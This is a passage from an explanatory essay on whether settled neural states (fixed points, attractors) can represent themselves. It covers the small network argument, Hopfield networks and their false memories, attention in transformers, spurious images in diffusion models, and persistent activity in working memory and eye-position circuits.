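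Nothing in this pair makes one neuron the record and the other the thing recorded, so when their activities don't match, it is hard to say which is wrong. The pair still resembles a tiny version of Kriegel's two-part account, in which one part of a conscious state represents another, because each neuron's activity depends on the other's and cutting either connection silences both. Suppose a disturbance lowers the second neuron to 0.5 while the first stays at 0.8. At the next step, the first is at 0.61 and the second is back at 0.8. A step later, the first is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.70. The mismatch alternates between the neurons as it shrinks because each neuron's activity is a transformed version of the other's activity one step earlier.

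### The small network argument

The same difficulty affects many theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) examined several proposed explanations of consciousness and for each one found a tiny network that meets its criterion but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
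|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronized firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together |
| Resonance between incoming signals and expectations | Seven neurons |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat: one sensory neuron that drives one output neuron |
| Complex connectivity | Nine neurons in three clusters |

The seven neurons are three that compete with one another, three input neurons connected to all of them, and one that controls how closely the input must match. The thermostat is unusual on this list because its two neurons form a feedforward network. The loop runs through the heater and the room, so a fixed point here is a state of the room and the thermostat together.

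Real brains are much bigger than these systems, but the difference matters only if a large network can do something that a small one can't. Herzog and colleagues ask us to imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours. There is no evident reason why this line should be conscious if a line of three isn't. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, add that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

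Attention doesn't solve the problem either, since a modeller can add it to a small network with one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Appealing to cognition also doesn't help, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people, presumably without experiencing anything. There is also experimental evidence that attention and some cognition occur unconsciously in humans.

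Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman made a more serious proposal, based on complexity. They suggested looking for a cluster that has many possible states and whose neurons interact strongly with one another but weakly with the rest of the network. Herzog and colleagues construct one from nine neurons in three weakly linked groups of three. Each neuron's state is a string of p bits. The neurons in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds and each later bit in half the time of the one before, so they agree on any number of bits in under 200 milliseconds. This works as a counterexample to the mathematical measure, but the network isn't very realistic, because the neurons would have to settle the tenth bit in about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a single nerve impulse.

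Choosing a different kind of attractor wouldn't rule out simple systems. Herzog and colleagues note that three neurons, each following one nonlinear equation, can produce stable fixed points, oscillations and chaos.

The argument is vulnerable because it depends on our confidence that the small networks are not conscious. Experiments on consciousness compare cases in which people see something with cases in which they miss it, and Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that no such comparison exists for a network of a few neurons. The objection to x = f(x) as a criterion of self-representation is stronger because it depends only on the claim that a resting pendulum doesn't represent anything, which one can defend without knowing which systems have experiences.

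### Accepting tiny conscious systems

A theorist can also accept the result, and Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as someone who grants each small network an almost vanishingly small amount of consciousness. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, Lamme (2006) suggests that we could define consciousness as recurrent processing. He doesn't discuss two-neuron networks, but two neurons in a loop do process signals recurrently. One of his reasons is that loops keep the neurons on both sides of a synapse active together, which triggers the synaptic changes that underlie learning. A two-neuron loop with changeable synapses would therefore seem to qualify. Lamme also writes of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", which might exclude weak loops but doesn't set a minimum size.

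Lamme's definition excludes the pendulum only because the pendulum has no neurons. *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, a forum post whose author later withdrew parts of it, points out that electrons also take part in recurrent processes, since an electron influences nearby particles, which influence it in turn. Anyone who wants to count neurons but not electrons or pendulums therefore needs a reason other than recurrence to treat neurons as special.

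In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers responds to a proposal that very simple neural networks could serve as models of consciousness. He asks why, if a network with a handful of units is enough, a thermostat would not be, since it distinguishes hot from cold. He then looks for a requirement that would exclude the thermostat. Requiring the ability to report an experience is too demanding, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences. Thinking about one's own mental states seems to be part of reflection rather than of experience as such. Complexity matters only through some further function that it makes possible. The remaining requirement is that a system makes certain distinctions and uses the information to control its behaviour. A thermostat does this, so Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

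By this standard, the thermostat qualifies but the pendulum does not. The two-neuron loop distinguishes strong pulses from weak ones, but it would qualify only if it also controlled something. The reasoning doesn't depend on whether a system settles. A thermostat that switches on and off forever distinguishes hot from cold and uses that distinction to control a heater, just as one that keeps the room at a steady 17 degrees does. The reasoning doesn't depend on self-representation either, since Chalmers thinks a creature could have experiences while thinking only about the world. Even a conscious thermostat would therefore be no evidence that fixed points represent themselves. Chalmers also doubts that such models explain consciousness, because they leave open why any processing should come with experience.

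Accepting that very small systems can be conscious creates a problem for large ones. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate groups of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, and ask whether the result would be one consciousness, still two, or several new ones. The brain would contain billions of such subsystems, and a theory would need a way to identify which of them is the person. A fixed-point criterion makes this harder, because when a network is at rest, so is every part of it, as long as the other parts stay fixed. A resting network of ten units therefore contains 1,023 groups of units whose states map to themselves, counting single units and the whole network.

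### Treating the criterion as necessary only

Another reply is that being settled is necessary for a state to be conscious but not sufficient. On this view, none of our three systems is a counterexample, since unconscious systems can settle too. Stephen Grossberg, who developed the theory of resonance, takes this position about resonant states, so the seven-neuron network doesn't refute him.

Herzog and colleagues think recurrence is probably necessary, but in a rather trivial way. Conscious perception seems to take several hundred milliseconds, while a single neuron holds a signal only briefly, so the brain needs loops to keep the signal going. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) questions whether recurrence is necessary, suggesting that people may consciously grasp the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. It also cites recurrent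 activity in the visual cortex for objects that people don't consciously see.

Even good evidence that consciousness requires loops wouldn't show that it requires fixed points, because a network can keep a signal going without settling. A necessary condition may also explain very little. Doerig and colleagues warn that whatever one adds to a theory to exclude the small networks may matter more than the theory's original mechanism. The same may be true of theories based on fixed points.

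### Adding a condition

The theories of content in the previous section suggest that one could add a consumer, the possibility of error, integration with other states, or a function that came from learning, evolution or design.

Integration excludes little if it means only that the parts affect one another. The two neurons meet this condition, and so do the pendulum's angle and speed. Kriegel requires a psychological process of integration, which would exclude all three systems, but mostly because the process has to be psychological.

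Having a function makes more difference to what a state represents, as it did for the robot that remembers taps. Two neurons that happen to connect in a laboratory dish have no function. Suppose the same pair had evolved in a fish, where a sudden shadow switches it on and its activity keeps the fish swimming away. The active state would then be about shadows, although the fixed point is at 0.8 in both the dish and the fish.

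These additions supply content about shadows, rooms and the vertical, but not about the state itself. For that, the system would need a use for information about its own condition. A slightly better thermostat, with three sensors, could have such a use. Suppose the sensors read 17, 18 and 26 degrees. The controller averages the sensors it currently trusts, then trusts only those within 5 degrees of that average. If it starts by trusting all three, the average is about 20.3, so it drops the sensor that reads 26. The new average is 17.5, the same two sensors pass the test, and nothing changes after that.

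The settled state now includes the three readings, the average, and a record of which sensors to trust. That record is about other parts of the thermostat. The controller uses this record, which can be wrong. If sunlight falls on two sensors, the readings might be 26, 26 and 18, and the controller will drop the only accurate one and settle on 26. So in a modest sense, one part of the state represents other parts of the same state, as Kriegel's more cautious picture requires.

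Here the fixed point does contribute something, because the average and the controller's choice of sensors depend on each other and agree only once the system has settled. But they can agree and still be inaccurate, as happened with the sunlit sensors, and a system can reach the same agreement without settling. In a single pass, a circuit could take the middle reading, 18, and reject any sensor more than 5 degrees away from it. It would reject the same sensor and, like the controller, would have a record that could be wrong.

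Doerig and colleagues point out that loops can generally be replaced in this way, since a feedforward network can approximate any input-output function that a recurrent network computes. They use this to argue against theories that tie consciousness to loops, because the two networks would behave identically in any experiment. In practice, though, a feedforward chain can hold a signal only for as many steps as it has layers, whereas the two neurons can hold theirs until something disturbs them. This gives a consumer more time to use the signal, which is a good reason for a brain or an engineer to use an attractor, whatever the signal is about.

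Few people would call the three-sensor thermostat conscious, so the liberality objection also applies to the two-part account of consciousness. A same-order theorist can reply that a record of which sensors to trust does not amount to awareness of being in a state, or that a thermostat has no mental states to be aware of. Either reply adds a requirement that neither the fixed point nor the record meets.

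## Hopfield networks: stored memories and false ones

A thermostat with its dial set has one resting temperature, and the pair of neurons had two resting states. A memory needs many more, one for each stored item, and it has to reach the right one from a fragment. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a simple network that does this. Hopfield's example was a stored reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The input "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the whole reference, and ideally so should the misspelt "Vannier".

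The network also settles into patterns that nobody stored. These false memories satisfy x = f(x), just as the true ones do, so they are a good test of what a settled state represents.

### How the network stores and recalls

Each of the N units has a state s of +1 or −1, for a neuron that fires or stays silent. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the arithmetic easier.) To store a set of patterns, one gives each pair of units i and j the weight

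w(i,j) = (1/N) × the sum, over all the patterns, of x(i)x(j)

and leaves every unit unconnected to itself. Each pattern in which two units agree adds 1/N to their weight, and each pattern in which they differ subtracts 1/N. This is a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue and updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. The unit adds up its input from the others,

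h(i) = the sum, over all other units j, of w(i,j)s(j)

and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, it stays as it is.

The energy of a state is

E = −½ × the sum, over all units i, of s(i)h(i)

When one unit changes, only the energy terms that involve it change. Because the weights are symmetric, the energy changes by −h(i) times the change in s(i). A unit flips only if its state disagrees with the sign of its input h(i), and it flips to match that sign, so each flip lowers the energy by 2|h(i)|. The network therefore always comes to rest in a state where every unit agrees with its input, and no further update changes that state.

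### Three memories in eight units

This example uses eight units and three patterns, with a different combination of the three patterns' signs at each unit. The last row of the table gives the majority sign at each unit.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
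| Majority | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

Units 1 and 2 agree in A and B but differ in C, so their weight is (1 + 1 − 1)/8 = 1/8. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three patterns, so theirs is −3/8. With the network in pattern A, the input to unit 1 from units 2 to 8 is

(1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/8 = 0.625

This agrees with the unit's state of +1. By symmetry, every other unit also has an input of size 0.625 with the correct sign, so A is stable. Its energy is −½ × 8 × 0.625 = −2.5. The same holds for B and C.

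Suppose a cue supplies only the first half of A. We hold those four units at +1, as Hopfield suggests for the known parts of a memory, and let the other four start in any state. The known units send each unknown unit a total of −0.5. The other three unknown units can offset at most 0.375 of this, so each unknown unit goes to −1 the first time it updates, and the network recovers all of A.

A cue that contains an error is riskier. Suppose the network starts in A, except that unit 4 is wrongly set to −1, and no units are held fixed. The energy is −1.25, and only units 4 and 5 disagree with their inputs. If unit 4 updates before unit 5, it flips back and the network returns to A; otherwise, unit 5 flips to +1 and the network settles in the majority state. The two outcomes are equally likely.

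The majority state is also stable. Units 1 and 8, where all three stored patterns agree, have inputs of size 1.125, and the other six have inputs of size 0.125. Each input has the same sign as its unit's state. The energy is −½ × (2 × 1.125 + 6 × 0.125) = −1.5. The majority state matches each stored pattern on six of the eight units but is not itself a stored pattern. Its residual is exactly zero, like A's.

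Larger networks do this too, though less often when they store few patterns. In Hopfield's simulations of 30 units with five stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (the same pattern with every sign reversed). About 10 per cent ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning", and the others settled very close to a memory.

### What makes a resting state a true memory

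*Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks* (McCallum, 2007) shows that storing three patterns of this kind always creates exactly four false ones, not counting mirror images. In our network, the other three false patterns are majority votes in which one or two of the stored patterns have their signs reversed. Of the 256 possible states, 14 are fixed points: the three stored patterns, the four false ones, and the mirror images of all seven.

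McCallum then stored three of the four false patterns in a new network, and the original three patterns appeared in it as false memories. Pattern A is therefore a true memory in the first network and a false one in the second, although the eight units take the same states in both.

In this example, examining the weights as well as the state would distinguish the majority state from the stored memory A, since its energy is higher than A's, but it can't distinguish a stored memory from its mirror image. The weights depend only on products of pairs of signs, so storing A and storing its mirror image produce identical weights. If one network is trained on A and another on its mirror image, and both are put in state A, they match in every unit and every connection. Only the first is recalling a pattern it learned, and that difference lies entirely in their training histories.

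So a true memory needs the right training history. Whether a false memory misrepresents anything depends on what the units stand for. Suppose each unit records one feature of a face, such as a beard or glasses, and the three patterns describe three people the system has met. The majority state then describes a specific fourth face. If the network settles into that state and a program uses it to answer "Whom have you met?", the answer is wrong, and the state seems to misrepresent the past.

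But if the patterns are arbitrary codes for three names, and single units mean nothing on their own, the majority state is not the code for any name. Here it seems better to say that the state has no content than that it is false. The network has still failed, because its function is to return one of the stored codes.

Overlap with the stored patterns doesn't help much in either case. The majority state is equally close to all three, so under a rule that accepted 75 per cent agreement it would count as a memory of three different people at once.

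In all these cases the content is about faces or names. Content about the resting state itself would be something like "this pattern is a real memory". Such content could be false, and a system could use it, so it is worth asking whether a Hopfield network has any.

### Capacity and the kinds of false memory

Our three patterns coexist easily because any two of them agree on exactly half the units. Random patterns overlap unevenly, and the interference grows as a network stores more of them. Hopfield put the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated a limit of 0.138 for very large networks, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets known as spin glasses. Just below this limit, about 1.5 per cent of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong,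 and above it recall collapses. A network of 1,000 units could hold about 138 random patterns, but only about 72 if recall has to be perfect.

False memories come in several kinds besides mirror images. Mixtures, such as our majority state, combine a few stored patterns. In a large network with random patterns, mixtures of three are stable only below about 0.03 patterns per unit. Spin-glass states have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern, and Amit and colleagues call only these "truly 'spurious'".

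Random noise can remove some of the mixtures. According to *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), mixtures become stable only when the noise falls below 46 per cent of the level at which the true memories disappear. Between these two levels, the network keeps its memories and loses its mixtures without needing a mechanism to tell them apart.

Some attractors are useful even though the network was never trained on them. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) studies one kind, called prototypes. A prototype forms when a network is trained on many distorted copies of a pattern and the undistorted original becomes an attractor, although it was not in the training set. If each copy flips each unit with probability p, the prototype's strength is proportional to n(1 − 2p)², where n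 is the number of copies. A hundred copies with a fifth of their units flipped therefore reinforce the prototype about as much as 36 perfect copies would. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) also reports that prototypes attract more strongly when there are more examples and the examples are more alike.

A prototype and our majority state are both false memories if we judge only by whether the network was shown the pattern. But a program could use either one to give a good answer to the question "What do these people typically look like?" We can tell from the training history whether a state is a memory of something the network learned. What the state is useful for, and arguably what it represents, also depends on which question the rest of the system uses it to answer.

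### Energy as a sign of a true memory

In our example, the stored patterns have lower energy than the majority state, so a threshold on energy would separate them. McCallum tried this in networks of 100 units. It worked perfectly with five stored patterns in the run he shows, but with fourteen, most of the false memories had lower energy than the true ones. This fits the calculation by Amit and colleagues, in which spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories once a network holds more than about 0.05 patterns per unit. McCallum also tried settling time, which showed no clear relation to whether a memory was true, and basin size, which helped only when the network stored few patterns.

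In *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, Robins and McCallum (2004) looked instead at how the energy is spread across the units. Each unit has its own energy, −s(i)h(i), and sorting these values gives the pattern's energy profile. Pattern A has a flat profile, with every unit at −0.625. In the majority state, two units are at −1.125 and six are at −0.125. The ratio of the least stable units' energy to that of the most stable units is 1 for A and about 0.11 for the majority state. In one of McCallum's networks of 100 units, the same ratio, calculated from the ten least and ten most stable units, was 0.496 for a learned pattern and 0.138 for a false one.

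Stored and false memories differ because Hebbian learning lowers the energy of every unit in a stored pattern by the same amount. A false memory is stable because stored patterns overlap, and this overlap supports some units strongly and others barely.

The best cut-off falls as the network stores more patterns, from about 0.4 with five to about 0.2 with fourteen in McCallum's examples. McAlister and colleagues did better than the cut-off in many cases by training simple classifiers on whole profiles from ten Hopfield networks, and these classifiers worked well on a hundred new networks. Neither approach can detect a mirror image, because reversing every sign leaves each unit's energy unchanged.

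### Whether the network can read its own energy

These tests show that a resting state and the network's weights together contain a good deal of information about whether the state is a true memory. The researchers extract this information from outside the network, and it is less clear that the network itself can do so.

Each unit computes its own input. In the majority state, unit 1 receives 1.125 and unit 2 receives only 0.125, and this unevenness shows that the memory is false. But each unit passes on only the sign of its input, so the rest of the network receives +1 from both. No unit adds up the energy or compares one unit's share of it with another's.

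Hopfield noticed this problem in 1982. He overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns, and none of them was stable. Familiar patterns still changed more slowly at first than unfamiliar ones, but he pointed out that detecting this difference would require additional neurons or devices that averaged over the whole group.

Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, calculated how many patterns such a reader could recognize. They defined the energy without the factor of one half. In a network of N units with K stored patterns, the energy starts at about −(N + K) for a familiar pattern and about −K for a new one. This gap is large enough to recognize about N²/2 patterns, or 5,000 for 100 units, compared with about 14 that the network could recall. Recognition is easier because it needs only one bit per pattern.

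However, this familiarity signal fades within about five rounds of updates. The speed at which the energy changes also distinguishes old patterns from new ones at first, and then goes to zero for both as the network settles. By the time x = f(x) holds, the network has lost most of the evidence about whether its original input was familiar. (The energy profile does work on settled states, but it answers a different question, whether the resting pattern is a learned one.)

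A brain would need some physical way to get at this information. Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, argue that a biologically plausible network can't check the Hopfield energy directly, so they use separate neurons to detect familiarity. They model the perirhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus where, in monkeys, about a quarter of the neurons respond strongly to new objects and only weakly or briefly once the objects are familiar. In the model, one layer of neurons represents the object, a second layer responds to familiarity, and "decision neurons" fire when most of the second layer fires. The decision neurons' firing triggers inhibition that silences the second layer, so its synapses stop changing. Otherwise, the second layer stays active and stores the new pattern.

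The decision neurons come much closer to representing something about the system's own condition than an attractor does. Their firing indicates that the system has already stored the present pattern, and other neurons use this signal to control learning. If the decision neurons fired by mistake, a new object would go unstored. But the signal is in different neurons from the pattern it concerns, which resembles Rosenthal's higher-order theory more than a same-order one. The signal also doesn't require the pattern to settle. In monkeys, the difference between new and familiar objects appears within 100 milliseconds.

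Hopfield describes one case in which a resting state signals that a cue is unfamiliar. With 0/1 units and raised thresholds, the all-silent state becomes a likely attractor, and cues that aren't close enough to any memory end up there. Hopfield calls this "positive recognition that the starting state is not familiar". If another circuit used the silence as a sign of unfamiliarity, the silence would have content, unlike that of a unit someone has switched off. The content would be about the cue, which is gone by then, and not about the silent state.

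McCallum uses the energy ratio to protect old memories while a network learns new ones. His program lets the network settle from random starts and retrains it on the patterns it finds. With an error-correcting learning rule instead of Hebb's, retraining only on patterns with a ratio above 0.25 roughly doubled the number of memories the network kept, to about 0.3 per unit. The judgment that a resting state is a genuine memory therefore guides what happens next, and mistakes do harm. At present the program makes this judgment. McCallum suggests that a brain might make it from differences in firing rates or from neurotransmitter outside the cells, but leaves the question open. Building such a circuit into the network would make the network represent something about its own resting state.

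### Dense associative memories and attention

Dense associative memories, a later type of Hopfield network, can store far more patterns. Their energy falls more steeply as the state gets closer to a stored pattern, so the nearest pattern dominates and the others interfere less. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) describes their capacity as growing faster than the number of units, often exponentially.

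In one version, known as a modern Hopfield network, the state q can take any values, not just ±1. The network scores each stored pattern by its overlap with q, multiplies the scores by a constant β, and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns:

q(t+1) = the sum, over all patterns k, of softmax(β x(k)·q(t)) x(k)

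*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that this update is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Attention compares a query with a set of keys and returns a weighted average of the corresponding values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives the conditions for an exact match: the keys and values must both be the stored patterns, and β must be 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. Transformers generally learn separate queries, keys and values, and add other processing around attention. They also pass the result to a different layer instead of repeating one update until it settles. An ordinary transformer therefore performs something like a single step of recall and doesn't settle into a resting state that could represent something.

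False memories can return if we repeat the update. Suppose we store A, B and C again, with β = 1/√8 (about 0.35), and start from the old majority state. This state overlaps equally with all three patterns, so the new state is their average, which is 1 at unit 1, −1 at unit 8, and 1/3 or −1/3 at the others. The average maps to itself, and each step shrinks a small disturbance by at least about 6 per cent, so it is an attractor even though it is not one of the stored patterns. With β = 1 the average is still a fixed point, but small differences between the three weights grow by a factor of about 2.7 per step, and the state typically moves to almost exactly one of the stored patterns.

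### False memories in image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) treat this process as an attempt to recall the training images. The energy that an ideal diffusion model would learn from a finite set of images has the same form as that of a dense associative memory, with the amount of noise corresponding to 1/β. Pham and colleagues therefore predicted that a model with too many images to memorize would develop false memories.

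They trained models on four collections of images, using 38 different amounts of data for each, and sorted the output by looking for duplicates. They counted an image as memorized if it closely matched a training image, and as spurious if it matched no training image but the model produced it repeatedly from different noise patterns. Images with no close match in either the training data or the rest of the output counted as generalized. The models mostly copied training images when they had little data and mostly produced new ones when they had a lot. Spurious images were most common at intermediate amounts of data.

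One spurious image, which the model generated more than once, shows a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, but not this image. It looks like a mixture, although Pham and colleagues point out that a spurious state needn't be one. A spurious state is defined by its basin of attraction.

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the training data are points on a circle. With two points, the model memorizes both. With nine, it develops low-energy states that match none of them. In the version by Pham and colleagues with a thousand points, the low-energy states form a continuous ring, and the model can produce any point on the circle.

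The new states at nine points are errors if the model is meant to store memories, but the first sign of success if it is meant to learn the circle. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes them in the second way, but notes that nobody has shown that they cause the later generalization. Similarly, the one-sleeved shirt is a false memory of the training set, a new design, or a poor picture of a typical shirt, depending on what someone wants from the model.

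Pham and colleagues had to compare generated images with the training images to tell copies from new images. A diffusion model can't make that comparison when it generates an image, and low energy would be a poor way to identify copies. In their models trained on one image collection, spurious images had the lowest average energy of the three kinds during the transition, below even the true memories.

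## Reverberating cell assemblies and working memory

A Hopfield network keeps its memories in its connections and uses activity only to recall them. Donald Hebb gave activity a larger role in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that neurons that often fire together form a "cell assembly", whose members excite one another strongly enough to keep firing for a while after the stimulus has gone. This continued activity represents the absent stimulus and gives the connections time to strengthen, so the assembly starts more easily next time. Rafael Lorente de Nó had suggested circuits of this kind in the 1930s, as Wickens notes in *Donald Olding Hebb*. Hebb added that thinking is a "phase sequence", in which one assembly activates the next.

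### Reverberations as representations

Daniel Amit, whose group had calculated the capacity of the Hopfield network, combined Hebb's idea with the mathematics of attractors. Amit (1995), in *The Hebbian Paradigm Reintegrated*, argued that a reverberation in a small patch of cortex is the brain's internal representation of the stimulus that started it. His evidence came from Yasushi Miyashita's group, which trained monkeys to remember abstract pictures. Some neurons kept firing after a picture disappeared, at rates that depended on the picture.

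Commentaries published with the article raised several objections. Ahissar (1995), in *Are single-cell data sufficient for testing neural network models?*, pointed out that other mechanisms can also keep neurons firing, and that recordings from single neurons can't tell them apart. Freeman (1995), in a commentary with the same title as Amit's article, thought the patch was too small, because perception depends on patterns across large areas of cortex, in which the nearly silent columns matter as much as the active ones. *The functional meaning of reverberations for sensoric and contextual encoding* (1995) suggested that reverberations might encode only the context of a stimulus. Hucka, Weaver and Kaplan (1995), in *Hebb's Accomplishments Misunderstood*, complained that Amit had left out what Hebb's assemblies were supposed to build. *How do local reverberations achieve global integration?*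 (1995) likewise found no proper account of the phase sequence.

Better recordings could settle some of these points, but they wouldn't explain how a reverberation comes to be about anything. Persistence is not enough, since a bell also keeps ringing after someone strikes it. But persistence does make a certain kind of error possible, because a state that outlasts its stimulus can drift while the facts stay the same, and an animal that acts on the drifted state will then make a mistake.

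### How a circuit keeps itself active

Take two groups of neurons that remember whether a cue appeared on the left or the right. Each group excites itself, and both excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons that holds both of them back. If L and R are the activities of the two groups, the left group's input is

1.5L − 0.5(L + R) = L − 0.5R

and the right group's input is R − 0.5L. Each group's next activity is g(input), where g is the function from the two-neuron loop, g(r) = r²/(r² + 0.16), or zero if the input is negative.

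Suppose a cue on the left raises L to 0.5 and noise raises R to 0.3. With no further input, L goes to 0.43, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.72 and settles at 0.8, while R drops to 0.02 and then to 0. If the starting values are swapped, R settles at 0.8 and L drops to 0. Self-excitation sustains the side that starts higher, and the shared inhibition silences the other. The circuit has three attractors: left active, right active and both silent. Like the robot's single unit, it stores which side the cue was on but not how strong it was.

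Other circuits hold a quantity in memory. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* describes a model in which two units can keep firing in the same ratio as the inputs that started them, so the circuit has a line of steady states. Releasing the units from local inhibition turns the line into separate points. A Simons Foundation article, *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019), compares the first arrangement to a ball on flat ground, which stays wherever someone puts it, and the second to a ball that must roll into one of two valleys.

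### The position of the eye

The best-known line of fixed points is in the network that holds the eyes still. After each quick eye movement, the muscles need a steady signal to keep the eyes from sliding back towards the centre, and the brain supplies this signal even in the dark. *The performance of mind* (2026) recounts how theorists first worked out that some network must produce a position signal by adding up the brief velocity signals that move the eyes. Researchers located the network in the brainstem about two decades later.

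For a minimal version, let two neurons hold the position in degrees to the right of centre, and let both take on the average of their present activities at each step:

x(t+1) = y(t+1) = (x(t) + y(t))/2

Every state in which the two neurons agree is a fixed point. If both are at 10 and a disturbance pushes one to 12, both go to 11 and stay there, leaving the eye a degree further to the right. The fixed points form a line that attracts nearby states, but no single point attracts its neighbours on the line. Because nothing pulls the neurons back along the line, a velocity signal that sends a pulse of 5 to both moves them from 11 to 16.

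The feedback has to be very exact. If it is one per cent too weak, only 37 per cent of the position signal remains after a hundred steps, and if one per cent too strong, the signal grows 2.7-fold. *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (Okamura, Baker and Hirata, 2011) calls these cases leaky and unstable. The real circuit may be more complex than a simple line. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) shows that many different balances of excitation and inhibition give a line attractor that fits the older recordings. When the researchers disturbed the circuit in zebrafish with light, the eyes moved towards the centre and stayed displaced.

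The states at 10 and 11 degrees sustain themselves in the same way, so how they do so can't explain why they stand for different eye positions. The difference comes from the connections to the eye muscles. If those connections were changed so that the eye turned half as far, the network would have the same fixed points, but they would stand for different positions. Okamura and colleagues report that neurons in the goldfish hindbrain also differ in which eye they follow. Of the neurons, 59 per cent followed both eyes, 37 per cent followed the eye on their own side and 4 per cent followed the opposite eye.

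The brain has some information about whether this circuit is holding steady. When the eye drifts in the light, the image slides across the retina, and *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025) suggests that the cerebellum uses such visual errors to tune the circuit's feedback. The sliding is a rough measure of the circuit's residual, but it can be wrong. Experimenters have made a goldfish's circuit leaky or unstable by moving the scene to imitate a drift. The brain therefore has a fallible signal that it uses to correct the circuit. But the signal starts in the retina, outside the state that holds the position, and one could argue that it is about the eye or the scene rather than the network.

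A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus is harder to classify, because it concerns the animal's own condition. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) found that activating chosen neurons moved the activity along the line, and that the change persisted. The position on the line appears to track how aggressive a male mouse is. The activity may represent the aggressive state, or it may only be part of being aggressive, as a racing heart is part of being frightened. It would be a better candidate for representation if another circuit used it as a measure of how aggressive the mouse was.

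### Firing during a delay

Working memory is the ability to hold a few things in mind for seconds, such as a phone number before dialling it. Funahashi and Procyk (2022) write in *Persistent Activity in the Brain* that Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander were the first to find neurons in the prefrontal cortex that kept firing while monkeys waited to respond. In the task that became standard, a monkey stares at a central spot while a light flashes somewhere around it, waits a few seconds, and then looks at where the light was. *Controlling Working Memory Operations by Selective Gating* describes neurons that fire through the delay after a flash in one direction and fall below their usual rate after a flash in the opposite direction. Their firing is also related to whether the monkey responds correctly.

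The usual model arranges the neurons in a ring, one for each direction. Neighbours excite each other and all share inhibition, so a bump of activity can rest anywhere on the ring. Noise should make the bump drift. Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18,184 trials with three monkeys in *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*. Each extra second of delay added less than a degree to the average error in two of the monkeys and nearly 5 degrees in the third. When the direction decoded from prefrontal activity was too far clockwise, the monkey's eye movement tended to be too, and this link grew stronger during the delay.

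A bump of activity that has drifted is still at a fixed point, just as the room still settled at a steady temperature when a lamp heated its thermostat. But the bump's position no longer matches the location of the flash two seconds earlier.

### Pushing the activity away

Persistent firing need not come from an attractor, so a stronger test is to disturb the activity and see whether it returns. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) did this in mice that had to wait before licking in one of two directions. During the wait, activity in a frontal area moved towards one of two endpoints, each corresponding to a direction. When the researchers briefly disturbed the activity with light, it usually returned to the same endpoint. Sometimes it moved to the other endpoint, and the mouse then tended to lick in the wrong direction.

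The left-right circuit behaves similarly. After a push from L = 0.8 and R = 0 to L = 0.5 and R = 0.3, it returns to its starting state, but a push to L = 0.3 and R = 0.5 ends with the right group active. The Simons Foundation reports that recordings from inside the mouse neurons showed no slowing of their internal dynamics during the delay, which suggests that the network sustains the activity. That network extends beyond the cortex. In *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop*, Guo, Inagaki and colleagues (2017) found that the same frontal area depends on a loop through the thalamus, deep in the brain. Amit's local patch is therefore too small to account for the persistence here, though not quite for the reason Freeman gave.

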